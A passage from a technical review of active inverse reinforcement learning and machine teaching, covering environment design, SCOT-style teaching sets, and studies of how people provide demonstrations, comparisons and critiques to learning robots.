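This arrangement resembles HI-IRL, where a failure also triggers the demonstration. In the version for single trajectories, the person starts from the state where the agent went wrong, because someone starting from the beginning might never reach it. However, a learner can make few mistakes without knowing the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, but it will learn nothing more about what the person values.

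### Looking for the environment where the estimate does worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret. For each environment T, the learner finds the policy π with the lowest average regret over its posterior, and then requests a demonstration where even this policy does badly:

choose T to maximise min over π of the average of [V\*(R, T) − V^π(R, T)],

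where V\* is the most reward an agent can collect in T if the true reward is R, V^π is what it collects by following π, and the average is over rewards R from the posterior.

In the six-cell grid, suppose grey is equally likely to be worth −5 or −10 and the learner can change the length of the detour from Y.

| White cells in the detour | Average regret if the agent crosses grey | Average regret if it goes round | Score |
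|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

The learner picks the eight-cell detour. With a detour of four or six cells, going round is at least as good as crossing under both values, and with twelve, crossing is better under both. An unsolvable maze also scores close to zero, because all policies do about equally badly there.

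The learner could add and move obstacles in a maze with three goals and strips of lava. After seeing two demonstrations in each of three mazes it had arranged, it located all three goals and most of the lava. It found only the nearest goal when the demonstrations came from a single fixed maze. It also missed goals when the mazes were random, and some of those mazes had no solution.

For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the posterior with a separate reward estimate for each environment seen so far. They compared three learners, each with 50 demonstrations. One chose its environments from a list of 20, one drew them at random from the same list, and one stayed in the original environment. The table gives the performance of agents trained on the learned rewards in ten new environments, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert.

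| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, varying the environment accounted for the whole improvement over a single environment, and choosing which environments to use added nothing. Choosing seems to have helped on the maze and Swimmer, but the gains are only 1.2 to 1.5 times their standard error. On Swimmer, a policy that copied actions from the original environment scored 130, well above the scores obtained with any of the learned rewards.

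### Measuring what an environment can reveal

Kleine Buening and colleagues gave no guarantee on how many demonstrations their method needs. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues give one for a different rule for choosing environments. Their learner chooses from a fixed list, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner scores each environment by how strongly the expert's behaviour there depends on the weights.

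The score uses the curvature of the optimal value. For example, an expert who follows the softmax with β = 1 might face a single choice between an action worth θ and one worth 0. The value of this choice, including a bonus for randomness, is ln(1 + e^θ). Its slope is the probability p that the expert takes the first action, and its curvature is p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes with θ. The curvature is 0.25 at θ = 0 but only 0.045 at θ = 3, where the expert takes the first action 95% of the time, so a demonstration there gives much less information about the exact value of θ. If both actions had the same result, the curvature would be zero and no number of demonstrations would help to estimate θ.

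With several weights, the curvature of environment P is a matrix, H_P. The method works as follows:

1. Cycle through the environments, with one or more demonstrations in each, until the estimate of the weights is reliable. This is the warm-up.
2. Estimate the weights by matching the features the learner expects to meet in each environment to those the expert met.
3. Compute H_P for every environment at the estimated weights, and add up the matrices for the environments already used, once for each round spent there. Call the sum H.
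4. Score each environment by the largest eigenvalue of H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2).
5. Request a demonstration in the environment with the highest score, and return to step 2.

Villin and colleagues call this score the information gain, although it is a ratio, not a number of bits. The score is high if behaviour in an environment depends on a combination of weights that the learner has little information about so far.

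Suppose there are two features. Environment 1 has curvature diag(4, 0), so it reveals only the first weight, and environment 2 has diag(0, 1), so it reveals only the second. After two demonstrations in the first and one in the second, the sum is

H = 2 · diag(4, 0) + diag(0, 1) = diag(8, 1).

For diagonal matrices, the score is the largest ratio between matching entries. It is 4/8 = 0.5 for environment 1 and 1/1 = 1 for environment 2, so the learner asks for a demonstration in environment 2. After that demonstration, both scores are 0.5. The 4 has no lasting effect, because behaviour in environment 1 is more sensitive to errors in its weight but demonstrations there also reduce those errors faster. With only these two environments, the rule alternates between them.

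The rule does better than cycling when the list contains near-duplicates. Suppose there are nine copies of environment 1 and one of environment 2. A learner that cycles through all ten gets 10 of its first 100 demonstrations in environment 2, which leaves a score of 0.1 there. With the rule, it gets 50 demonstrations in each kind of environment, which leaves a score of 0.02.

### What the guarantee covers

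Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret in every environment on the list is at most about

d · D / N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. N is the total number of demonstrations and d is the number of independent combinations of weights that the environments can reveal. D is at least d/β and grows if random dynamics make the demonstrations noisier. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore roughly halves the limit. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up, whereas for cycling the same analysis replaces d with the number of environments. In an environment outside the list, there may also be a permanent error from combinations of weights that no listed environment reveals.

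The proof assumes that the learner knows the features and the dynamics, and that the expert follows the softmax with a known β and the same weights everywhere. If the expert behaves as though the weights were slightly different, the limit increases by an amount proportional to the expert's own regret, and more demonstrations do not remove this increase. When the cause is a wrong value of β, doubling the mismatch roughly quadruples the increase. The theorem does not cover a perfect expert, whose behaviour contains too little information about the size of the weights.

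The warm-up must also use at most half of the demonstrations. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, each trajectory had 100 steps and β was 20. With those settings, meeting their condition for ending the warm-up would take at least tens of billions of demonstrations. The experiments used 100 demonstrations, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Villin and colleagues treat the length of the warm-up as a setting to tune, and used a third of the demonstrations for it.

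### Up to five times fewer demonstrations

A simulated expert provided all the demonstrations, choosing actions by the softmax with the same β that the learner assumed. Villin and colleagues averaged each result over 20 runs. In the first tests, each list had ten environments with 20 states and five actions. Choosing between the environments made no difference when all ten were equivalent, and the rule chose them about equally often when they all differed from one another to a similar degree. The rule was most useful when some environments resembled each other and others were different.

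The next table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100, when the researchers used each method's result in 1,000 new environments.

| Method | Evenly varied list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Highest score after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
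| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly varied list, nearly all of the improvement over a single environment came from using several environments. On the uneven list, cycling through environments was barely better than copying actions from a single environment, and choosing environments by score reduced the worst regret by a further 36%.

The largest reduction in demonstrations came on a list of 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals. Without the warm-up that the proof relies on, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to match the worst regret that cycling reached with 100. With the warm-up, the learner needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version that skipped it.

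Cycling may also be a weak baseline, because it needs 100 demonstrations to visit every maze once. Villin and colleagues built each maze by adding walls to the one before, so neighbours on the list are similar. If the cycle followed the list, many of its early demonstrations would have repeated each other, and drawing mazes at random might have done better. The rule also beat cycling on lists of 5 and 20 mazes. A version of the rule that chose all the mazes before seeing any demonstrations did worse than cycling.

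The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule is meant to avoid such mazes. The simulated expert wandered at random in them, which showed the learner that all the reachable cells were worth the same. A person would probably search for a way through before giving up, and a learner that assumed softmax behaviour could mistake the search for a preference for certain cells.

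## The fewest demonstrations a perfect teacher would need

A teacher who knows the reward can work out in advance which candidate rewards each demonstration would rule out, and show only the most useful demonstrations. A learner that chooses its own queries has to guess which ones will help, because it doesn't know the reward yet. Machine teaching is the study of how to find the smallest set of examples that teaches a given lesson. Brown and Niekum apply it to IRL by looking for the smallest set of demonstrations from which the learner will infer a reward whose policy has a regret of at most ε.

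Such a teacher has few direct uses, because it needs the reward as a list of numbers to plan the demonstrations and could send that list to the learner instead. It is more useful as a benchmark for learners that ask questions, and for teaching people, who can't load the list. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same mathematics to choose demonstrations that teach people how a robot will behave, assuming that people learn from them by something like IRL.

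### The rewards that fit one policy

The teacher aims to convey the behavioural equivalence class, the set of all reward weights under which the expert's policy is optimal, rather than the exact reward. Each comparison between an optimal action and an alternative gives an inequality on the weights, and together these inequalities bound the class. A demonstration supplies the inequalities for the states it passes through. In the six-cell grid, the class is *w* ≤ 0 and *g* ≤ 3*w*. The walk from Y supplies both inequalities, but the walk from X supplies the weaker *g* ≤ *w* instead of the second.

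A learner can have regret if its reward is at the edge of the class, where ties occur. For example, if white is worth 0 and grey −1, the expert's policy is optimal, but so is pacing between two white cells forever. Brown and Niekum's claim that a learner has no regret if its reward is in the class and isn't the same in every state is therefore not quite true. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, avoid such ties by requiring the expert's action to be strictly better than the others. They study a learner that copies actions, but the geometry is the same.

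### Choosing demonstrations that cover the inequalities

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

1. Find the optimal policy for the true reward. For every state and action, compute the discounted amount of each feature that the agent can expect to meet if it takes that action and then follows the policy.
2. Write down all the inequalities that define the equivalence class.
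3. Remove the redundant ones.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from every possible starting state and work out which of the remaining inequalities each one covers.
5. Pick the candidate that covers the most uncovered inequalities, and repeat until none are left.

An inequality is redundant if the others imply it. In the six-cell grid, *g* ≤ *w* is redundant because *g* ≤ 3*w*, and 3*w* ≤ *w* whenever *w* is zero or negative. The algorithm tests each inequality by leaving it out and using linear programming to check whether any weights satisfy the others but violate it.

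Suppose a robot crosses a park with paved, grassy and muddy cells. Four inequalities define the class, and each comes from a junction where the expert makes a choice.

| | Inequality | What the expert does at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grass ≤ 2 × paved | Takes two paved cells to avoid one of grass |
| 2 | grass ≥ 4 × paved | Crosses one cell of grass to avoid four paved ones |
| 3 | mud ≤ 5 × paved | Takes five paved cells to avoid one of mud |
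| 4 | mud ≥ 8 × paved | Crosses one cell of mud to avoid eight paved ones |

If a paved cell is worth −1, grass must be worth between −4 and −2, and mud between −8 and −5. None of the four inequalities is redundant. The teacher can choose from three walks.

| Walk | Inequalities covered | New ones at the first pick | New ones at the second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | – |
| B | 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |
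| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm picks A, then B, and stops. No single walk covers all four inequalities, so two is the minimum.

Greedy selection doesn't always find the minimum. Suppose walk A covered inequalities 1 and 2, B covered 2 and 3, and C covered 3 and 4. Each walk would cover two inequalities, so the algorithm could pick any of them first. If it started with B, it would still need both A and C, even though A and C alone cover all four.

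A good teacher sometimes needs very few examples. Bharti and colleagues describe a game played on a board with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player has to take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if several tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but the learner scores each slot using only its position and its diamond's number of edges, so two boards can teach the whole rule. On the first, the player takes the diamond in slot 1 over one in slot 6 with one edge fewer, which shows that an extra edge outweighs five places to the right. On the second, two diamonds tie for the most edges and the player takes the one on the right.

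### Why the smaller set taught less

Before SCOT, *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) measured the learner's remaining uncertainty by the volume of weights that the demonstrations hadn't ruled out. Its teacher draws random weights from a cube, computes the share that satisfies every inequality so far, and adds the demonstration that reduces this share the most. In the six-cell grid, with both weights between −1 and 1, the walk from X leaves 12.5% of the possible weights and the walk from Y leaves 4.2%, so the teacher shows the walk from Y.

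They tested the method on four navigation tasks with three features each. The chosen demonstrations tended to start where two routes were almost equally good, because a choice there gives the most information about the trade-off between them. A learner taught from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to perform about as well on the first two tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two.

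Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single state-action pair. The older method normally stops at a volume threshold that someone has to tune for each task. Brown and Niekum instead stopped it when no new demonstration reduced the estimated volume.

| Method | State-action pairs | Regret | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
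| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| SCOT with redundant inequalities | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

With its best setting, the volume method took nearly three hours and chose about half as many pairs as SCOT, but it stopped before it had taught the task. One reason is that it runs out of samples inside the remaining region. If that region takes up one part in 100,000 of the cube, 10,000 random points will probably all miss it. The estimated volume is then zero, no further demonstration can reduce it, and the teacher stops. More samples postpone this but take longer to check.

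Ties cause the same failure. If grass and gravel are equally good and the teacher demonstrates a route over each from the same state, the learner can conclude that their weights are equal. The weights that satisfy this equality form a flat sheet with no volume, so by the method's measure nothing is left to learn, even if no demonstration has shown the learner any mud.

Brown and Niekum drew 20 random pairs from the optimal policy, which left 17.7 on average, presumably after they removed repeats. These did surprisingly well, with a regret of only 0.015, so most of the volume method's regret came from showing too few pairs. Choosing pairs with SCOT made more difference to the share of wrong actions, which fell from 10.1% with random pairs to 0.7%. Most of the mistakes that remained after random teaching must have lost little reward.

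Removing the redundant inequalities did more to reduce the number of pairs. Without this step, the teacher demonstrated the right action in most of the 81 cells, and the extra demonstrations barely helped the learner.

### Rating query rules against the teacher

Brown and Niekum then used SCOT to judge how well learners choose their own queries. On 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features, each learner picked a state, received a 20-step demonstration from it and updated its reward by Bayesian IRL. The study compared random queries with the entropy rule, the risk-aware rule and Cui and Niekum's rule, which picks the state where a demonstration is expected to change the posterior most.

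All the rules did about equally well at first. As the number of queries grew, the entropy rule ended up no better than random, while the other two kept an advantage over it. The risk-aware rule came close to the teacher, even though only the teacher knew the reward. The results appear only as curves, with no percentage for the remaining gap.

Brown and Niekum note that the entropy rule had also failed to beat random queries in earlier tests on complex tasks. But in the 2009 test every cell had its own reward, whereas here 100 cells shared ten weights, so answers should have generalised much better. The rule more likely failed here because it ignores how much reward a wrong action loses. They also describe the rule as querying the state with the highest action entropy. If they computed it that way, the learner may have kept querying states where several actions were equally good.

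### How firm the lower bound is

SCOT's greedy set can be larger than the smallest one, as in the park, so a learner that chooses its queries well could need fewer demonstrations than SCOT selects. SCOT's result is therefore not always a lower bound on the number of queries a learner needs, although Brown and Niekum describe it as one.

They also state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. But this ratio, about 63%, applies when the number of demonstrations is fixed. If a teacher can give only ten, greedy selection covers at least 63% as many inequalities as the best ten would. The ratio doesn't limit how many more demonstrations the teacher needs to cover the rest. Cakmak and Lopes use it correctly, for the amount of uncertainty that a fixed number of demonstrations removes.

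For covering everything, the usual guarantee is logarithmic. The greedy set is at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

times as large as the smallest one, where m is the largest number of inequalities that one demonstration covers. This sum grows roughly as the logarithm of m. Bharti and colleagues give a logarithmic ratio for their version of the problem and prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

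With four actions, a single state-action pair covers at most three inequalities, so the greedy set is at most 1.83 times the size of the smallest. The greedy sets in the 9×9 grids averaged 17.16 pairs, so the smallest sets covering the same inequalities must average at least 9.4. A 20-step demonstration could cover up to 60 inequalities, which raises the bound to 4.7 times. Greedy selection often does better than these worst-case bounds. Bharti and colleagues found that it returned the smallest possible set on all 12 sizes of a geometric test problem.

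Even the smallest cover wouldn't be a lower bound for every learner. Covering all the inequalities guarantees success with a learner that might choose any reward consistent with the demonstrations, but a particular learner may choose well with fewer demonstrations. In the six-cell grid, a learner that has seen only the walk from X already behaves perfectly if its prior leads it to estimate grey at −4. A query rule could therefore beat SCOT's curve, although the curve is a demanding standard.

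### Several environments and other kinds of feedback

SCOT teaches within a single environment, where some rewards remain indistinguishable however many demonstrations the teacher gives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to a set of environments. The teacher collects the distinct inequalities available across all the training environments. It greedily picks environments that together provide them all, then picks feedback within those environments until it has covered every inequality.

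The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two trajectories, a correction to the learner's trajectory or an emergency stop. In the researchers' example grid, five demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than five pieces of any other type of feedback, because each demonstration shows that the expert's choices beat many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward further than demonstrations do, because they can also rank two bad trajectories.

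This helps in the six-cell grid, where no optimal demonstration can reveal whether grey is worth −5 or −10. Someone could instead ask the expert to compare the short cut from Y with a pointless walk through ten white cells, which scores −10 either way. The short cut scores −6 if grey is worth −5, so the expert would prefer it, but −11 if grey is worth −10, so the expert would prefer the walk.

Larian and colleagues tested the teacher on 50 random 6×6 grids and 50 layouts of a maze with lava, holding out ten of each. Over ten runs, the learned reward had no regret in the held-out grids with any kind of feedback, and almost none in the held-out mazes. A baseline that drew the same amount of feedback at random had more regret. When both used demonstrations, the teacher needed fewer environments than the baseline, 4.3 versus 5.2 for the grids and 5.5 versus 7.1 for the mazes.

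The baseline used more environments and still did worse, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the teacher chose both the environments and the feedback within them, and the baseline did neither, so we can't tell from this comparison which choice mattered more, although Larian and colleagues emphasise the environments. Their expert also never made a mistake, and they leave noisy human feedback to future work.

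### When the learner knows it has a teacher

Ordinary IRL treats a demonstration as something the expert happened to do. A learner designed to assume that the expert is teaching can also draw inferences from the expert's choice of that demonstration over others. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) found that people demonstrate differently when they are teaching, and that even standard IRL learns better from those demonstrations.

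Brown and Niekum's BIO-IRL (Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL) builds this reasoning into the likelihood. For demonstrations D and a candidate reward R, the likelihood is proportional to

exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R),

where the product is the usual softmax likelihood of the expert's actions. To compute the gap, the learner imagines that R is the true reward and runs SCOT to see what a perfect teacher would have shown. It then compares how closely the inequalities from the real demonstrations, and from an equally large set of ideal ones, match the full equivalence class. The number λ expresses how confident the learner is that the expert is teaching well. With λ = 0, BIO-IRL is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

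Suppose a teacher who can give only one demonstration in the six-cell grid shows the walk from X. If grey were worth −5, the walk from Y would have taught everything, so a good teacher would have shown that instead. If grey were worth −2, the class would be defined by *g* ≤ *w* and *g* ≥ 3*w*. No single walk covers both constraints, so the walk from X would be a sensible choice. The learner can therefore infer that grey is probably closer to −2 than to −5, which it couldn't infer from the actions alone.

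This inference depends on the assumption that the expert is teaching. If the expert was just doing the task and happened to start at X, grey could well be worth −5. The learner would then make the same mistake as in the earlier example, cutting through the grey cell from Y and losing 2, but with more confidence.

Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task in which a ball on a 6×6 table has to go into one of four bins, using 50 random sets of preferences. BIO-IRL learned the preferences from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. SCOT chose the demonstrations exactly as BIO-IRL assumes a teacher would, which is the best case for the method. The experiment didn't include a careless teacher or a demonstrator who wasn't teaching. BIO-IRL must also solve a teaching problem for each candidate reward, which adds computation to a method that is already slow on large tasks.

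### When the teacher can't see inside the learner

SCOT prepares all its demonstrations in advance and relies on the learner to weigh them together. Many learners take a small step after each demonstration and then move on, so they may need several examples of one lesson or a reminder of an old one. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, have the teacher watch the learner's policy and choose the next demonstration accordingly. It picks the one with the largest value of

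Π [expert's probability of a in s] / [learner's probability of a in s],

multiplied over the state-action pairs in the demonstration. If the expert steers round a stone with probability 0.95 and the learner with probability 0.19, that step contributes a factor of 5. A step that the learner already takes as often as the expert contributes a factor of 1. The teacher therefore shows behaviour that is typical of the expert and still unlikely for the learner.

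The teacher can use this rule without knowing how the learner updates its reward. For a maximum causal entropy learner in a task without randomness, Yengera and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. In a simulated driving task, their teacher consistently did better than SCOT. It also returned to skills the learner had begun to lose, which a fixed set of demonstrations can't do.

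But the teacher needs to know the learner's policy in every state. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2024), the teacher sees only one trajectory per round. It picks the starting state using a version of the risk-aware rule that gives less weight to older trajectories, because the learner has changed since producing them. It then watches what the learner does from that state, uses IRL to estimate the learner's current reward and policy, and chooses a demonstration by the rule of Yengera and colleagues.

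They tested this on 40 short simulated roads with hazards such as stones, cars and pedestrians. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reduce the learner's regret to each level, averaged over 16 runs.

| Teacher | Regret of 2 | Regret of 1 | Regret of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Chosen demonstrations, random starting states for the learner | 13 | 25 | 49 |
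| Chosen demonstrations and starting states | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| The same, but with standard IRL and the original risk-aware rule | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Full knowledge of the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Choosing where to watch the learner helped most early on, reducing the rounds needed to reach a regret of 2 from 13 to 8. For a regret of 0.5, it saved only three rounds out of 49, and nearly all of the improvement over random teaching came from choosing the demonstrations. Even so, the teacher needed 19 more rounds than it would have if it could see the learner's policy.

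The teacher with the unmodified methods did worse than one that chose demonstrations at random. It assumed that all the trajectories came from a learner that never changed, so its estimate mixed current mistakes with ones the learner had already corrected.

Despite the paper's title, the learner in this experiment copied actions and had no reward function. The teacher modeled the learner by fitting a reward function to it anyway, and still taught it in about half as many rounds as random demonstrations required. This suggests that the teacher can manage with a rough model of the learner, as long as the model is up to date.

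## What targeted teaching asks of people

Someone who demonstrates part of a task also has to get into position, assess the situation and wait while the learner updates its reward. HI-IRL's simulated expert didn't have to do any of this. A count of demonstrated steps doesn't include this extra time, so a method can require fewer steps and still take more of a person's time.

The times below are invented for illustration. The example uses the earlier task with three legs of ten steps, where the learner fails the middle leg twice. Each step takes one second. The alternative to targeted teaching is five full demonstrations in one sitting, which we assume would teach the learner equally well.

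| Seconds of the person's time | Five full demonstrations | HI-IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Naming two subgoals | 0 | 60 |
| Getting ready for each demonstration | 50 | 50 |
| Demonstrating | 150 | 50 |
| Watching the learner's attempts | 0 | 80 |
| Waiting for three updates | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 200 | 285 |

HI-IRL cuts the demonstrated steps by two thirds but takes 43% more time. Preparing for three demonstrations takes as long as preparing for five, because the person needs 20 seconds to reach the middle leg and get oriented, compared with 10 seconds at the usual start. If the questions were about unrelated single states, switching between them could take up most of the session.

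Small changes reverse the result. If a program monitored the attempts and found the subgoals, HI-IRL would take 145 seconds. If each demonstrated step took five seconds, as it might when someone moves a robot arm by hand, the full demonstrations would take 800 seconds and HI-IRL 485. Partial demonstrations therefore save the most time when steps are slow to demonstrate and attempts are quick to check.

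### Which kinds of input people find easy

Seconds don't show how tiring the work is. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four kinds of input with 144 people recruited online. Half of them worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning images. Everyone used all four kinds of input, answering five questions with each. For the spacecraft, these were

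- showing: fly the landing with four keys
- categorizing: give a recorded landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- sorting: pick the better of two landings
- evaluating: mark the best part of one landing with a slider.

In both tasks, people took longest on evaluating and rated it the most mentally demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use. Showing was among the easiest, even though it offers far more possible responses than a choice between two buttons. In the spacecraft task, people ranked showing first, ahead of sorting, categorizing and evaluating. In the caption task, they preferred categorizing.

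People's ratings of their effort did not match an indirect measure of it. While they worked, participants pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slower reactions indicated a heavier mental load. In the caption task, people reacted fastest while evaluating, the type of input they had rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slower tasks may have left people more time to notice the circle. The study took its frustration question from NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, but used no other items from it.

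The ratings agree with the joystick study by Hou and colleagues, where people found short takeovers more demanding than full demonstrations from starting points the learner had chosen. The ratings may not carry over to a robot arm, which is much harder to steer than a spacecraft controlled with four keys. Koppol and colleagues did not train a learner on the answers, so their study doesn't show which type of input would have taught it the most per minute.

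### Whether people can choose the lesson themselves

Cakmak and Lopes tested whether people naturally pick informative demonstrations, which would reduce the learner's need to request them. They used the same four navigation tasks as for their teaching algorithm. Each of 80 online participants taught one task by choosing a starting square, and a program then drew the best route from there. Half of the participants were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half also got a short explanation that they should show all types of terrain and start where there were several good alternatives.

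For each group of ten people, the table gives the number who taught as well as the algorithm and the average share of possible reward weights that their demonstrations failed to rule out.

| Task | Optimal teachers, unaided | Optimal teachers, with advice | Weights left, unaided | Weights left, with advice | Weights left by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ground costs the same | 3 | 4 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
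| Dark ground costs ten times as much | 0 | 4 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two equally good goals | 2 | 6 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| One goal worth twice the other | 0 | 3 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Only 5 of 40 people taught optimally without advice, compared with 17 of 40 with it. The reduction in remaining weights was statistically clear only for the second task, but with ten people per group, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. Some participants assumed that the longest path would teach the most, and others started right beside the goal, where few choices remained. In a Georgia Tech news release about a different study, Cakmak said that people teach robots badly because they "don't understand the robots' learning mechanism".

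This is good evidence for letting the learner choose the starting state, at least with untrained teachers. But the participants could not make a mistake on the route itself. The advice sends them to places where two routes are almost equally good, which is where someone who had to drive the route would be most likely to choose wrongly.

Suppose a learner must infer which of two routes is better and assigns equal probability to both answers. A perfect expert's choice always provides 1 bit of information. If the expert chooses according to the softmax with β = 1, the choice provides 0.47 bits when the routes' total rewards differ by 2, but only 0.002 bits when they differ by 0.1. Asking this expert about a near-tie is therefore nearly useless, even though a perfect expert's choice would settle the question. Rules based on expected information gain, such as Reward-EIG, already account for this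 if they use the right value of β.

### How people take to a learner that asks

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon. The lessons were about labels, not rewards. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle above a square, and people taught it by arranging paper shapes and saying whether each arrangement was a house. Each person taught four concepts, one in each of these modes:

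- Simon asked no questions.
- Simon asked a question after every example.
- Simon asked only when the person's last example had taught it nothing, or when few useful examples remained.
- Simon asked only when the person invited a question.

When Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. All three modes with questions gave more accurate results, and people enjoyed them more and thought Simon was more intelligent. However, the mode without questions always came first, and each mode used a different concept, so practice or an easier concept could explain some of the improvement.

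The questions did not save a significant amount of time. People kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept because they underestimated its progress. In the mode without questions, they tended to overestimate its accuracy, which can lead a teacher to stop too soon. A learner with a stopping rule, like the one in risk-aware active IRL, could help in both cases by signaling when to finish, provided it estimated its own errors correctly.

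Constant questions also made people feel less in control. Some said they played only a minor part in the lesson, while one found it "really easy because I didn't have to think". When Cakmak and colleagues made people choose between the last two modes, two thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves.

People sometimes ignored the questions. Simon could ask for only one of the two shapes to change at a time, so it sometimes had to request an uninformative arrangement before it could reach a useful one. Several people noticed this, tested Simon on the arrangement and found that it already answered correctly. In the mode where Simon chose when to ask, most of the questions people declined were requests for these uninformative arrangements. The query rules for IRL assume that every question gets an answer, but if a learner repeatedly asks about jail, its teacher might stop answering before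 it has asked all its questions.

### Judging an attempt instead of demonstrating

Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish requests for a demonstration from requests for a label and questions about features. In the six-cell grid, a robot asking a feature question might ask whether colour matters. From a "no", it would learn that *w* and *g* are equal, but from a "yes" it would not learn how much they differ. Such answers take a second to give but contain less information than a demonstrated walk through the grid.

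Critiques are a form of labelling in which the person judges the learner's own attempt. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the learner proposes a path and the person divides it into good and bad segments. The person only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it, so someone in a remote call centre could help a robot they could not steer.

Their method, ARC, treats every step in a good stretch as a demonstrated action, with its usual softmax probability p, and gives each step in a bad stretch the likelihood 1 − p. Rejecting an action usually gives the learner less information than naming the right one. If exactly one of four actions is right and all four are equally likely, naming it gives 2 bits and rejecting one of the others gives 0.42. A right-or-wrong verdict on a randomly chosen action gives 0.81 bits on average. Over eight unrelated states, verdicts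 give an average total of 6.5 bits, compared with 16 from demonstrated actions.

The verdicts may still teach more for the same effort, because one cut can label several steps. In 8×8 grids, paths of eight steps needed two cuts on average. Cui and Niekum compared ARC with the entropy rule, which received eight demonstrated actions per round. ARC did worse at first in grids with 48 features but slowly caught up. When they counted a cut as the same effort as a demonstrated action, ARC did better throughout.

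That count is doubtful because the person has to watch and judge all eight steps before deciding where to cut. The evaluating task in Koppol and colleagues' study was similar, and people found it slower and harder than any other kind of input. ARC's results came from a simulated expert, and Cui and Niekum left testing with people for later work. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down for the whole path would be easier to give, but it would not show which step was wrong.

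### Fourteen minutes to choose a question

ARC also takes a long time to choose which path to show. It draws candidate paths from policies that are optimal under different sampled rewards, so that each path looks purposeful to the person judging it. For every step of every candidate, it samples one posterior as if the person had approved the step and another as if they had rejected it. It then shows the person the path whose expected verdicts would change the posterior most.

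Brown and colleagues timed this against their risk-aware rule on 8×8 grids with 48 features. Here, the rule chooses the state where the learner's proposed path begins.

| Rule for choosing the path | Seconds per query |
|---|---|
| Random start | 0.0015 |
| Risk-aware | 0.0101 |
| ARC | 865.7 |

ARC reduced regret more per query, but a person would spend 2 hours and 24 minutes waiting for ten of its queries. If they need 30 seconds to judge a path, they could answer about 30 risk-aware queries in the time one ARC query takes. ARC's advantage per query would have to be very large to make up for the wait.

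The times for the two fast rules probably leave out the posterior update after each answer. Even the random rule needs an up-to-date policy to generate its path, and sampling thousands of rewards in 1.5 milliseconds is implausible. A person would therefore wait longer than 0.01 seconds for the next risk-aware query, although ARC would still be far slower. Faster computers have shortened the wait since 2018, but ARC still has to sample extra posteriors for each candidate step.

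### One demonstration, then comparisons

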